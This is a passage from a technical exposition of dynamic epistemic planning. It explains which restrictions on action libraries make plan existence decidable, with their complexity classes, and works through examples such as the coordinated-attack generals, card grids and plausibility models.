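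For an S5 agent, if we merge worlds with the same facts and ignore those the agent has already ruled out, every remaining world in these states is linked to every other. An action without postconditions can only remove worlds from such a state. It cannot build a row of symbols, because any copies it makes have the same facts as their originals and merge with them. A plan therefore needs at most one action per initial world, the limit mentioned earlier, which puts the problem in NP.

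Finding the right worlds to remove can still be hard. Achilleos shows this by translating the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of truth values makes a formula true, into planning. Take the formula "p or q, but not both". The initial state has the actual world, a world where only p is true and a world where only q is true. One action removes the p world and another removes the q world. The goal is "the agent considers p possible or considers q possible, but not both", which is false at the start and true after either removal. A formula with 50 variables gives a state with 51 worlds, and a plan needs at most 50 actions, but there are 2^50, or about 10^15, sets of worlds it could remove. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so planning for this kind of agent is too.

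### Is depth the right measure?

Now that the last class is settled, the table is of little use to a checker. A library belongs to a decidable class if every condition in it has depth 0. Once any condition has depth 1, the classification alone no longer guarantees decidability, and limiting depth does not restore that guarantee.

Achilleos suggests, more optimistically, that modal depth is the wrong measure of how hard these problems are. The number puzzle has depth 1 and is easy to check, and plan existence for public announcements is decidable even at depth 100. Yet a few actions of depth 1 can encode a tile puzzle whose answer nobody knows.

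The tile-laying actions work only if several events are possible at the same world. Tile 1 uses the bottom supply world with the symbol 1 three times in one update, and without such overlaps the rows could not grow. If the preconditions of an action's events exclude one another, each world produces at most one copy and the state cannot get larger. Achilleos points to this restriction and to limits on plan length as ways of making the problem decidable, and neither restricts how deeply the conditions may nest knowledge.

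## Libraries for which unreachability can be decided

Plan existence becomes decidable if a library's actions cannot enlarge the state or if their conditions mention only facts. A limit on the length of plans also makes it decidable, and so does having a single agent who satisfies the S5 principles. Each restriction leaves the checker with something finite to search:

| Restriction | What becomes finite | Cost of deciding plan existence |
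|---|---|---|
| Conditions mention only facts, T(0, 0) | The memory needed to recognise violating plans | At most (k + 1)-EXPTIME for a goal of depth k |
| The same, and no action changes a fact, T(0, −1) | The number of times an action is worth repeating | PSPACE-complete |
| Actions cannot enlarge the state or change facts | The number of useful actions in a plan | NP-complete |
| Actions cannot enlarge the state but can change facts | The number of reachable states | PSPACE-complete |
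| Plans have at most β actions | The number of plans | PSPACE-complete |
| One S5 agent | The number of distinct states | At most exponential memory |

EXPTIME is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in time 2^p, where p is a polynomial in the size of the input. The time limit for 2-EXPTIME is 2^(2^p), and each later class, starting with 3-EXPTIME, adds another exponential.

### Conditions that mention only facts

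Yu, Wen and Liu proved in 2013 that plan existence is decidable for T(0, 0), the class that includes the generals' task. Bolander and colleagues present a later proof, by Aucher, Maubert and Pinchinat, that uses finite automata. A finite automaton reads a sequence of symbols once, from left to right, and then accepts or rejects it. Its only memory is which of its finitely many internal states it is in.

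The sequences in this proof are histories. A world's history is the initial world it came from, followed by the events that produced it. Let e1 and e2 be the delivery and capture of a message from a to b, and let f1 and f2 be the delivery and capture of a message from b to a. After two messages, the actual world has the history w1 e1 f1.

An automaton can recognise histories by keeping track of the true facts, because they alone determine which events can come next:

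| Facts now true | After e1 | After f1 | After e2 or f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {d, m_a} | {d, m_b} | Impossible | {d} |
| {m_a} | Impossible | Impossible | { } |
| {d, m_b} | Impossible | {d, m_a} | {d} |
| {d} | Impossible | Impossible | {d} |
| { } | Impossible | Impossible | { } |

Adding a starting state, in which the automaton reads w1 or w2, gives six internal states. The method would fail here if an event had a precondition such as K_b d, because the truth of K_b d depends on other histories too.

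Two histories are linked for an agent if they have the same length and, at every position, the agent cannot tell their symbols apart. General a confuses only e1 with e2, while general b confuses w1 with w2 and f1 with f2. An automaton that reads two histories side by side can therefore check whether an agent confuses them.

Suppose the forbidden goal is K_a m_b, "a knows that the messenger is with b". As a statement about histories, it becomes a formula of first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there is": for every history y that a cannot tell apart from x, m_b is true at the end of y. The checker turns this formula into an automaton in four steps:

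1. It builds an automaton that accepts a pair of histories x and y if a confuses them and m_b is false at the end of y.
2. It changes the automaton so that it reads only x and guesses y. The automaton now accepts x if a suitable y exists, which means that K_a m_b is false.
3. It reverses the answers, so that the automaton accepts x exactly when K_a m_b is true.
4. It keeps only the histories of actual worlds, which start with w1 and contain only the marked events e1 and f1.

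Each remaining history corresponds to one plan, so the final automaton accepts exactly the violating plans. If it accepts none, the library is safe. A checker can always decide whether the automaton accepts any plan by searching its finitely many states for a path to an accepting state.

To reverse the answers, the automaton has to follow all possible guesses at once. It does this by remembering every combination of facts that a cannot rule out:

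| Actual history | Combinations of facts that a cannot rule out | K_a m_b |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | {d, m_a} | False |
| w1 e1 | {d, m_b} and {d} | False |
| w1 e1 f1 | {d, m_a} | False |
| w1 e1 f1 e1 | {d, m_b} and {d} | False |

After the second message, the automaton returns to the internal state it was in after reading w1, and from then on it alternates between two states. Neither is accepting, so the library is safe.

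For the forbidden goal K_b d, the same construction tracks the combinations of true facts that b cannot rule out. These are {d, m_a} and {m_a} at the start, {d, m_b} after one message, and {d, m_a} and {d} after two. The fact d is true in every combination from the first message onwards, so the automaton accepts every plan with at least one action. Bolander and colleagues note that one can also use such an automaton to determine whether there are infinitely many plans, and to find the shortest plan or, if events have costs, the one with the lowest total cost.

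### The price of each level of knowledge

Reversing the answers of an automaton with q internal states may require up to 2^q states to follow all its guesses, and each further level of knowledge in the goal requires another reversal. With 10 facts, the first automaton needs about 2^10 states, a goal of depth 1 may need about 2^1024, and a goal of depth 2 may need about 2^(2^1024).

This matches the best known general bound. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) places the problem in (k + 1)-EXPTIME for goals of depth k, and *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) gives the same bound. The bound is an upper limit, and a particular library may need far less. For the goal K_a m_b, the automaton visited only two of its possible states on actual histories.

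A second way to decide this class follows from a result behind the depth-bounded planner of Bolander and colleagues. If two epistemic states agree on all formulas up to depth b, and the same action, with conditions of depth at most m, is applicable in both, then the resulting states agree on all formulas up to depth b − m. For fact-only actions m is 0, so the agreement never weakens. A checker with a goal of depth k may therefore treat states as equal whenever they agree up to depth k. With finitely many facts and agents, only finitely many states can be told apart at that depth, so a search that records the states it has visited must end.

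For the generals, the states after n messages and after n + 2 messages agree up to depth n, so a program checking a goal of depth k needs to examine only the first k + 2 states, from s0 to s_(k+1). For the goal K_a m_b, which has depth 1, these are s0, s1 and s2.

In the number puzzle, the planner's failure at a low bound did not prove safety, because each announcement used up some of the depth. Fact-only actions use up no depth, so if the planner starts with the goal's depth as its bound, records the states it visits and runs out of new ones, it has proved the library safe.

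### What fact-only conditions leave out

T(0, 0) excludes tasks in which a nurse gives a drug only if she knows that the patient is not allergic to it, because the precondition K_nurse ¬allergic has depth 1. A modeller could replace this precondition with a fact such as "the nurse has read the chart", but the check would then cover the real nurse only if everyone who reads the chart learns about allergies from it. The generals' task makes a similar substitution, since general b's reply requires the messenger to be with b rather than b to know of the attack.

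The method also assumes a finite list of facts. Neyrand and Pinchinat (2022), in *On the Role of Postconditions in Dynamic First-Order Epistemic Logic*, studied actions that concern infinitely many objects, with finite automata describing the initial facts about those objects. Plan existence remains decidable if postconditions contain no phrases such as "for some object". Allowing such phrases makes the problem undecidable, even with one world and one event.

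The proof uses a planning problem in which no agent is uncertain about anything and the objects are all configurations of a Turing machine. At the start, a relation p holds between each configuration and the next. The only action adds p(x, y) whenever p(x, z) and p(z, y) hold for some z, so after n uses, p covers all runs of up to 2^n steps. The goal is for p to connect an initial configuration to a final one, and some plan reaches it exactly when the machine accepts some input.

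### Actions that only pass on facts

In T(0, −1), preconditions mention only facts, and actions never change any facts. Whether an event can occur at a world depends only on that world's facts, so two actions produce the same worlds and links in either order. The result of a plan therefore depends on how many times each action occurs, not on the order of the actions.

A plan also never needs to use an action more than |a|^d times, where |a| is the action's size (the total number of its events, links and formula symbols) and d is the depth of the goal. An action of size 10 has to occur at most 100 times for a goal of depth 2, and 100,000 times for a goal of depth 5. With three actions of size 10 and a goal of depth 2, the checker has 101³ = 1,030,301 combinations to test, whereas the same three actions form about 10^143 sequences of length 300.

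Testing one combination can still be hard, because a hundred uses of an action with two events may turn one world into 2^100 worlds. Charrier and colleagues proved in 2016 that polynomial memory is enough, which established that the problem is PSPACE-complete. Their algorithm represents each world by a short list of numbers and evaluates the goal formula without storing all the worlds at once.

*Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, 2015) found sharper limits by looking at how an action's events link to one another, regardless of which agents the links belong to. In a chain, each event links only to the next, and the last may link to itself. In a tree, an event may link to several others, and the final events, called leaves, may link to themselves.

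| Links between an action's events | Useful repetitions of the action | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|
| A single event | 1 | NP-complete |
| A chain | 1 | NP-complete |
| A tree | At most the number of leaves | PSPACE-complete |
| Any | At most (number of events)^d | PSPACE-complete |

The proof counts the paths that start at the marked event. A chain has only one path that cannot be extended, so using the action a second time adds nothing, while a tree has one such path for each leaf. Trees can still encode hard problems, because an action can split each world into one where a variable is true and one where it is false. With n such actions, the state becomes a decision tree that covers all 2^n combinations of truth values.

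Counting paths does not always give the lowest limit. For example, a private announcement tells agent a that p is true, while b believes nothing has happened. It has two events, so the general limit for a goal of depth 2 is four repetitions. Counting paths lowers this to three, but one use is always enough. In the slides for the paper, Bolander and colleagues conclude that no action in a library of public and private announcements of facts ever needs to be used twice.

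Their example has three actions: telling a privately that p is true, telling b privately, and telling both publicly. Suppose the forbidden goal is that both know p but neither knows that the other knows. Since each action is needed at most once and order does not matter, the checker has only 2³ = 8 combinations to test. Only the combination of both private announcements without the public one reaches the goal.

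The class T(0, −1) excludes collecting the parcel from the post office, because this changes the parcel's location. The restriction to chains and trees also excludes an email that may get lost, if the sender cannot tell whether it has arrived. The events "arrived" and "lost" are then linked in both directions, and a tree has no links that lead back.

### Actions that cannot enlarge the state

Bolander and colleagues define an action as *separable* if the preconditions of any two of its events contradict each other. Unlike a tile-laying action, a separable action never makes more than one copy of a world. Its conditions may mention knowledge at any depth.

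Public actions, which have a single event, are always separable. Another separable action is the husband opening a letter in front of the daughter to find out whether the parcel has arrived. This action has two events, one requiring that the parcel has arrived and the other that it has not. The husband can tell the events apart and the daughter cannot, but she sees that he now knows whether the parcel has arrived.

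If separable actions change no facts, each use removes a world, removes a link or does nothing. A plan therefore never needs more steps than the total number of worlds and links in the initial state. The limit is lower if all actions are public announcements. The number puzzle with N = 6 has six possible worlds, and a truthful announcement never removes the actual one, so a plan needs at most five announcements. Because plans are this short, the problem is in NP, but it is also NP-complete, so finding the right announcements can still be slow.

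Separable actions that change facts can keep rewriting the state for a long time, but the state always fits in a fixed amount of memory, so the checker can search in polynomial memory, as in classical planning. The problem is PSPACE-complete, because classical planning is the special case with one world and is already PSPACE-hard. Kominis and Geffner gave an efficient translation into classical planning for libraries of public announcements, public changes of facts and observed discoveries like the husband's, so a checker for these libraries can use an ordinary planner.

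Separability excludes choosing a secret code. Suppose general a sets one digit of a code to 0 or 1, and b sees him do it but not which digit he chooses. Setting the digit to 0 and setting it to 1 are both possible at every world, so each choice doubles the number of worlds. After eight digits, one world has become 256, which cannot merge because their facts differ. Separability also excludes private messages. In a private announcement of p, the event "a hears p" can occur wherever p is true and "nothing happens" can occur anywhere, so both can occur wherever p is true.

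The definition is stricter than necessary. A state also stays small if two events have compatible preconditions but no reachable world satisfies both. Bolander and colleagues note that this weaker condition is hard to check in advance. They suggest running the same algorithm anyway and stopping if the state gets larger. If the algorithm stops for this reason, it has not determined whether the library is safe.

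### Plans of limited length

Limiting the number of actions makes unreachability decidable for every library, including those that encode universal machines, because the checker can test every permitted sequence. Bolander and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the task gives the limit β in unary, as a row of β strokes. A limit of 1,000 then takes 1,000 symbols to write instead of four. Complexity theory measures the time and memory a problem requires relative to the length of its input, and if β were written in decimal, a plan could be exponentially longer than the input.

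The states can be much larger than the plans. The checker avoids writing out their worlds by treating "after some action from the library, φ is true" as a formula and evaluating it in the initial state. Nesting the operator "after some action from the library" β times expresses "some plan of length β reaches the goal". To include shorter plans, the checker adds an action that does nothing.

Checking a single plan can be this hard too, whereas in classical planning a program can simply replay the plan. The 2015 paper by Bolander and colleagues shows that deciding whether a given sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-hard, even if all the actions are trees with fact-only preconditions and no postconditions. Testing all plans of up to β actions is therefore no harder, in terms of complexity class, than testing one.

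Under this restriction, the check does not cover anything that happens after the last permitted action. A warehouse robot that reads a sensor once a minute performs 1,440 actions a day, so a certificate for 1,000 actions covers less than a day. Restarting the robot does not renew the certificate if people and other robots remember what happened before. Two sessions of 1,000 actions then count as one plan of 2,000, unless the checker examines every state in which the second session might begin.

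### One S5 agent

If we count bisimilar states as one, a state with a single S5 agent depends only on which facts are true and which combinations of facts the agent considers possible. This holds after any number of actions, provided the links between events also satisfy S5.

With n facts, there are 2^n combinations of true and false, any of which could be the actual one. The agent must consider the actual combination possible, and it may or may not consider each of the other 2^n − 1 possible. This gives 2^n × 2^(2^n − 1) = 2^(n + 2^n − 1) states. With a single fact p there are four, since p can be true or false and the agent may or may not know which.

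| Facts | Distinct states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 68,719,476,736 |
| 10 | A number with 311 digits |

The checker can instantly list the states for three facts, but not for ten. It can save memory with the halfway-point method from classical planning, which stores only a few states at each level. Since one state may contain up to 2^n worlds, the method still needs exponential memory in the worst case. If the actions also leave facts unchanged, the problem becomes NP-complete.

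*Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2013) covers plans whose instructions depend on what the agent has learned, such as "if you know that the valve is open, close it". Deciding whether such a plan can guarantee the goal is 2-EXPTIME-complete in general. For plans without loops, it is EXPSPACE-complete if actions only change facts, meaning it needs exponential memory in the worst case, and PSPACE-complete if actions only provide information.

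The single agent can be someone other than the planner. In the birthday present story, the parent can plan with full knowledge of the facts while the daughter is the one uncertain agent, and "the daughter knows" can be the forbidden goal. An S5 agent has no false beliefs, so the restriction excludes moving the parcel while the daughter is out of the room if she then wrongly believes it is still where it was. It also excludes telling the husband without her noticing, if the model has to represent what he knows too.

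### When somebody else also acts

The plan existence problem assumes that the planner chooses every action. Maubert and colleagues studied a game in which a controller and an environment take turns, and asked whether the controller can reach the goal whatever the environment does. Both players know the actual state. The agents whose knowledge is part of the goal watch but do not act.

| Actions | Does a plan exist? | Can the controller force the goal? |
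|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Public actions that may change facts | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Fact-only conditions, goal of depth k | At most (k + 1)-EXPTIME | At most (k + 1)-EXPTIME |

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose general a sends the messenger and the enemy then decides whether to capture him. Some sequence of moves leads to K_b d, so the combined library is unsafe if the attack must stay secret from b. But a cannot force K_b d, because the enemy can capture the messenger every time.

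To cover every possible behaviour of the environment, a checker should therefore add the environment's actions to the library and solve the ordinary plan existence problem. To decide whether a careful controller can keep a hostile environment from bringing about the forbidden state, the checker can swap their roles and test whether the environment can force that state.

When conditions refer only to facts, the proof turns the task into a game with finitely many positions. After the first move, a position records the last event, the facts now true and whose turn it is. The generals' example has two initial worlds, four events and three facts, so it has at most 2 + 4 × 8 × 2 = 66 positions. What the agents know still depends on the whole history, so the complexity rises with the depth of the goal.

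Decidability for fact-only conditions depends on the players seeing the full state. Maubert and colleagues also let the agents choose actions, each relying only on what it has observed. Whether a team of two can force a goal is then undecidable, even if all conditions mention only facts. The problem becomes decidable again if all actions are public, or if the team's members can be ranked so that each knows at least as much as the next.

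## Limits on what agents can know about one another

Restricting a library's actions does not limit what agents can know about one another. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) leaves the actions unrestricted and adds an axiom to S5 that limits what agents can know about each other's knowledge. The paper concludes that this makes plan existence decidable, but the proof contains an error, and the theorem is false for libraries that can change facts. Other planners limit how deeply agents can reason, or translate nested beliefs into plain facts. Their searches can end, but a finding that no plan exists often holds only within the method's limits.

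### The commutativity axiom

The axiom is K_a K_b φ → K_b K_a φ, for any two agents a and b and any formula φ. If a knows that b knows something, then b knows that a knows it. Burigana and colleagues call this *commutativity*, because the order of the two agents no longer matters. They consider it reasonable for teams that cooperate in the open. It rules out one-way observation. For example, if a parent secretly watches their daughter read a delivery note, the parent knows that she knows about the parcel, but she does not know that the parent knows.

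The axiom requires that if an a-link followed by a b-link leads from one world to another, then a b-link followed by an a-link also does.

Nested knowledge then simplifies, because K_a K_a φ means the same as K_a φ in S5, and repeated operators merge once the axiom has brought them together. For example, K_a K_b K_a K_b φ becomes K_a K_a K_b K_b φ, which is equivalent to K_a K_b φ. Every statement of the form "a knows that b knows that a knows ... φ" therefore follows from K_a K_b φ, so K_a K_b φ is enough to make φ common knowledge between a and b. In a group of n agents, one operator per agent is enough for common knowledge, and any world reachable by a chain of links is reachable in at most n links.

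### Why the states can still grow

Burigana and colleagues count a plan as valid only if every state it passes through satisfies the axiom. In their decidability proof, they infer from the limit of n links that two worlds are bisimilar if they agree on all formulas up to depth n + 1. With finitely many facts and agents, only finitely many worlds can differ at that depth. There would then be a limit on the size of every contracted state (the smallest bisimilar version), and an exhaustive search would end.

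The inference from short distances to few worlds is wrong. Suppose a and b each draw a card from their own pack, numbered 1 to N, and see only their own card. The language has a single fact, p, which is true when b's number is no higher than a's. The axiom holds because any card of a's can occur with any card of b's. For N = 3 there are nine worlds:

| | b has 1 | b has 2 | b has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
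| **a has 1** | p | ¬p | ¬p |
| **a has 2** | p | p | ¬p |
| **a has 3** | p | p | p |

No two of these worlds are bisimilar. Agent b knows p only when holding a 1, and must hold a 3 to know that if p is true, a knows it. Formulas can therefore identify b's card. They can also identify a's card, since a knows p only when holding a 3, and must hold a 1 to consider it possible that b has a 2 and p is false. The same reasoning works for larger packs, using deeper formulas. With N = 100 there are 10,000 worlds and none can merge, so the number of facts and agents does not limit the size of a contracted state.

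The proof goes wrong where it replaces long paths with short ones. If two worlds agree up to some depth, each short path from one has a matching path from the other, but the matching path need not end at the same world as the long path it is supposed to replace.

States that grow without limit do not by themselves make a problem undecidable, as the generals' task shows. But a grid like this has room for the tape of a Turing machine. Let a confuse the worlds in each row and b the worlds in each column. The diagonal worlds represent the squares of the tape, and the world to the right of each square, except the last, is a connector. For three squares, with each world written as (row, column), this gives

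(1,1) –a– (1,2) –b– (2,2) –a– (2,3) –b– (3,3)

where (1,2) and (2,3) are the connectors. Two facts mark the squares and connectors, and all facts are false in the rest of the grid. A formula can read the next square with K̂_a(connector ∧ K̂_b(square ∧ ...)), and the previous one with a and b swapped. A single action carries out a step of the machine and lengthens the tape:

| Event | Where it can occur | What it does |
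|---|---|---|
| Step (marked) | Everywhere | Updates the squares according to the machine's rules |
| New row | The last row | Makes a copy with all facts false |
| New column | The last column | Makes a copy with all facts false, except that the copy of the last square becomes a connector |
| New corner | The last square | Makes a new blank square |

Agent a cannot tell "step" from "new column", or "new row" from "new corner". Agent b cannot tell "step" from "new row", or "new column" from "new corner". The result is again a complete grid, with one more row and one more column, so it satisfies the axiom. Preconditions of depth 2 are enough to find the last row and column. The operators K̂_a K̂_b reach every world in the grid, so a plan for the goal K̂_a K̂_b "the machine has halted" exists exactly when the machine halts.

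Plan existence under the commutativity axiom is therefore undecidable for two agents if actions can change facts. It is also undecidable for any larger number of agents, because the encoding still works when we add agents who can tell all worlds and events apart. The encoding does not settle whether plan existence is decidable when actions only pass on information.

### Weaker versions of the axiom

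Burigana and colleagues also studied two weaker axioms for less closely knit groups. One allows a swap only after the pair of operators has occurred k times in a row, for a fixed k greater than 1:

(K_a K_b)^k φ → (K_b K_a)^k φ

Weak commutativity allows any reordering of a sequence of ℓ different agents, where ℓ is fixed and at most the total number of agents.

| Axiom | Agents | Verdict in the 2023 paper | Verdict if actions can change facts |
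|---|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | 2 or more | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Repeated pairs, k > 1 | 2 | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Repeated pairs, k > 1 | 3 or more | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Weak commutativity | 2 or more | Decidable | Undecidable |

The last column follows from the grid encoding, because states that satisfy the full axiom also satisfy the weaker ones. The paper's own undecidability result, for three or more agents, adapts Aucher and Bolander's encoding of two-counter machines and does not depend on the faulty step. With a third agent c, a chain can follow the pattern a, b, c, a, b, c without repeating a pair, so the axiom does not shorten it.

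Burigana and colleagues applied their theorem to two existing planning systems, the one by Kominis and Geffner and the part of the action language mA* that satisfies S5. Plan existence is still decidable for both, but for a different reason. Their actions are separable, so the actions cannot enlarge the state.

### What the axiom removes from the generals' task

The generals' initial state satisfies the axiom, but the state after the first message does not. General b knows that a knows of the attack, since a decided on it, but a does not know that b knows. A planner that enforces the axiom therefore rejects the first delivery. No other action is applicable, so the planner stops and returns "no". Burigana and colleagues use this to show that the generals can never attain common knowledge, which is correct.

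The same planner also returns "no" when the forbidden goal is K_b d ("b knows of the attack"), even though a single message makes K_b d true. A checker that used this planner would certify an unsafe library.

The repeated-pairs axiom only delays the error. It rejects message number 2k − 1, so with k = 2 it permits two messages and rejects the third. The checker now finds the violation if K_b d is forbidden, but misses it if K_b K_a K_b d is forbidden, because that formula first becomes true after the third message. For every k, the checker misses some violation that first occurs with message 2k − 1.

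A violation found under any of these axioms is also a violation in the original task, because the same plan works there. A finding that no violation is reachable carries over only if the search ended without rejecting a state. If the agents act in the open, the action library should already reflect this, and there may be nothing to reject. Burigana and colleagues suggest repairing invalid states instead of rejecting them, but the checker would then examine states that differ from those the original actions produce.

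### Planners with a limit on reasoning depth

The depth-bounded planner of Bolander and colleagues limits reasoning to depth b and also doesn't restrict the actions. A formula of depth b cannot depend on worlds more than b links from the actual one, and a world k links away matters only up to depth b − k. The planner drops a world if another world closer to the actual one agrees with it on all formulas up to that remaining depth. After a hundred messages, the generals' chain has 102 worlds, but with b = 2 the planner keeps two.

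The planner gives the reduced worlds standard names, so two states that agree up to depth b have identical reduced versions. It can then detect a visited state by looking it up, without comparing link structures. It also records whether a reduction has lost anything. If nothing was lost, the next state keeps the full bound. Otherwise, each action lowers the bound by the depth of its conditions.

The complete algorithm never answers "no", but a search with a fixed b does end if it records visited states. Its failure proves the goal unreachable in the original task in some cases:

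- If all conditions mention only facts, a bound equal to the depth of the goal is enough.
- If no reduction lost anything and the bound excluded no action, the search has covered every reachable state.
- If the conditions have depth at most c and the goal has depth o, a bound of cu + o rules out all plans of up to u actions. It does not rule out longer ones.

Anne and Bill's number puzzle illustrates the second case. With N = 2 and b = 2, the planner keeps both possible worlds in full, and each truthful announcement leads back to the same state. Its failure to find a plan therefore proves that Anne and Bill can never learn each other's numbers. With N = 6, the planner discards some of the worlds under the same bound, so failing to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists.

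If the conditions and the goal have depth 1, ruling out plans of up to ten actions requires a bound of 11. The general time limit for a bound b is (b + 1)-EXPTIME, which here is a tower of twelve exponentials. Bolander and colleagues also showed that the problem is tractable when the number of agents, the number of facts, the depth of the goal, the depth of the conditions and the length of the plan all have fixed limits. Their result does not cover cases where any of these is unlimited.

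The 2024 experiments compared the depth-bounded planner with a breadth-first search that keeps each state's full contraction. The depth-bounded planner was consistently faster on standard benchmarks such as Coin in the Box and Selective Communication. The experiments also included a new task called Switches, in which one agent must turn on n switches, each in the presence of a different supervisor. Everyone else believes that nothing has happened, so the full states get deeper with every action. The goal concerns only facts, so the depth-bounded planner can use b = 0 and keep a single world.

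| Switches | Depth-bounded search | Search with full states |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 3 minutes | No result after 30 minutes |

The method performs best on Switches, because the plan requires no reasoning about knowledge. In the 2025 conference version, Bolander and colleagues report that their planner DAEDALUS also outperformed EFP 2.0, an established epistemic planner, on several benchmarks. The 2024 timings measure how quickly the algorithm finds plans. They cannot measure how long it takes to prove a library safe, because the version tested stops only when it finds a plan.

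Feng and Lakemeyer (2026), in *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, use a model that limits how deeply agents can reason about one another. The model is written in the situation calculus, a logic for describing actions and their effects. Each agent has a theory of how actions work, which includes theories of the other agents' theories, down to a fixed depth. The planner translates questions about future states into questions about the initial state without exceeding that depth, which makes planning decidable. If the planner reports that a goal is unreachable, that result is conclusive for a task written in this form, but not for one where agents can reason to any depth.

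### Translating nested beliefs into facts

An epistemic planner can also treat a statement such as "a believes that b believes d" as a single fact and pass the task to a classical planner. Muise and colleagues do this for formulas built from plain facts with only "not" and "agent a believes that". According to *What you get is what you see* (2019), they add conditional effects to the actions to keep the beliefs coherent. For instance, an action that makes b believe d must also stop b from believing ¬d.

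The number of such formulas is finite if their depth is limited, but it grows quickly with depth. With three facts and two agents, there are 126 formulas up to depth 2 and 8,190 up to depth 5, not counting double negations. This fits the benchmark results in Burigana's tutorial *Epistemic Planning* (2025), where Muise and colleagues' planner outperformed EFP 2.0 on smaller problems but did worse on those that needed deeper reasoning.

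Limiting the form of beliefs can also make a checker miss violations. Suppose general b learns that the messenger is with either general a or general b, and later that he is not with a. In an epistemic state, b then knows that the messenger is with b, written K_b m_b. A translation without "or" inside beliefs cannot store the first piece of information, so b never draws this conclusion. If K_b m_b is the forbidden goal, the checker may wrongly report that no plan reaches it.

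Burigana compares this translation with two others:

| Translation | What it allows | What a "no" from an exhaustive search covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kominis and Geffner | Public changes of facts; observations and announcements that everyone notices, even if only some learn the result | The original task, if all its actions are of these kinds |
| Muise and colleagues | Private actions too, but only beliefs of the restricted form | The translated task; the original only if it needs no other beliefs and no greater depth |
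| Cooper and colleagues | Statements that an agent, or all agents jointly, can see whether something is true; common knowledge; simultaneous actions | The original task, if this language can express it exactly |

These guarantees hold only if the planner searches the translated task exhaustively. Better guidance helps it find a plan sooner, and *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) derives such guidance from graph neural networks. If no plan exists, the planner still has to explore or rule out every branch, but some heuristics can help here too. For MEPK, a planner that works directly with formulas about belief, Burigana describes a heuristic that detects some beliefs an agent can never lose. If agent a has such a belief in p and the goal requires a to believe ¬p, the planner can discard the branch, because no continuation reaches the goal.

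## Planning by plausibility

An S5 agent can be uncertain but never mistaken, yet real plans often fail because someone expected one outcome and got another. To represent such mistakes, logicians rank the possible worlds by how plausible an agent finds them. With this ranking, they can also define a plan that reaches its goal as long as nothing unexpected happens. A program can still decide whether a plan exists for one agent, but no program can do so for every library when there are two or more agents.

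### Worlds in order of plausibility

Andersen, Bolander and Jensen (2013), in *Don't Plan for the Unexpected*, define a *plausibility model* for a single agent. Like an epistemic state, it has possible worlds, S5 links and lists of facts, but it also ranks the worlds by plausibility. Any two worlds can be compared, though they may tie, and every non-empty set of worlds has at least one most plausible member.

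As before, the agent knows what is true in every world she cannot rule out. She believes what is true in the most plausible of these worlds. Her beliefs can be false, because the actual world may be one she finds less plausible. The plausibility ranking also determines how she would change her mind. Conditional on ψ, she believes whatever is true in the most plausible of the worlds where ψ is true.

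Models of future situations have to separate what an agent will learn by acting from what she still won't know afterwards. Before tossing a coin, she does not know how it will land, but she will know afterwards if she can see it. A plausibility model links the possible outcomes, or worlds, that she will still be unable to tell apart after acting. Each group of linked worlds is an *information cell*. The plausibility ranking covers the worlds in all cells. The agent *expects* what is true in the most plausible worlds overall. Once she is in a particular cell, she *believes* what is true in the most plausible worlds of that cell.

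### The latest event takes priority

Actions have a ranking too, which orders their events. The product update forms pairs of worlds and events and computes the links as before. It then ranks the pairs by comparing the events first:

- If e is more plausible than f, then (w, e) is more plausible than (v, f).
- If e and f are equally plausible, (w, e) and (v, f) are in the same order as w and v.

New information therefore overrides old beliefs, and old beliefs decide only where the new information leaves a tie.

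Suppose a coin lies heads up on a table, and the agent thinks it is biased towards heads. The 2013 paper describes three actions:

| Action | Its events | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin in the open | Heads (more plausible) and tails; she can tell them apart | Two worlds in separate cells, heads more plausible |
| Shuffle the coin under a cup | The same two events, but she cannot tell them apart | Two worlds in one cell, heads more plausible |
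| Lift the cup | Seeing heads and seeing tails, equally plausible; she can tell them apart | The link disappears and the ranking stays |

Before an open toss, the agent expects the coin to land heads and expects to learn the result. After shuffling the coin under a cup, she believes that it shows heads but does not know it. Lifting the cup then gives the same model as an open toss. The two possible events, revealing heads and revealing tails, are equally plausible, so heads stays ranked as more plausible than tails.

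In another example, an agent near the end of the month tries to pay for a beer with a debit card. She thinks her account is probably empty. The card reader normally accepts the payment if there is money and refuses it if there is none, but it can also malfunction, which is less plausible. The update gives four pairs, here in order of plausibility:

| Rank | Account | Event | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
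| 1 | Empty | Normal refusal | Fails |
| 2 | Has money | Normal acceptance | Succeeds |
| 3 | Empty | Malfunction | Fails |
| 4 | Has money | Malfunction | Fails |

Pair 2 comes before pair 3 because a malfunction is the less plausible event, even though she finds an empty account more plausible. Pairs 1 and 3 have the same facts, so they merge.

She will see whether the payment succeeds but not why, so pairs 1, 3 and 4 form one cell and pair 2 forms another. She expects to end up in the first cell, where she will know that the payment failed and believe, without being certain, that the account is empty. This cell contains the least plausible world but not the second most plausible one, because a failed payment rules out pair 2 but not pair 4.

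### Four kinds of solution

Since some actions reveal information, plans can contain instructions such as "if the light is on, descend". An agent can follow such an instruction only if she knows at that point whether the condition is true. For this reason, Andersen and colleagues read each condition as "the agent knows that φ". An action is applicable if, in every world she considers possible, at least one of its events can occur.

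They define four kinds of solution, depending on which outcomes have to reach the goal:

- A *strong solution* reaches the goal whatever happens.
- A *strong plausibility solution* reaches it if every action has one of its most plausible outcomes.
- A *weak plausibility solution* reaches it for at least one series of most plausible outcomes.
- A *weak solution* reaches it for at least one series of outcomes, however implausible.

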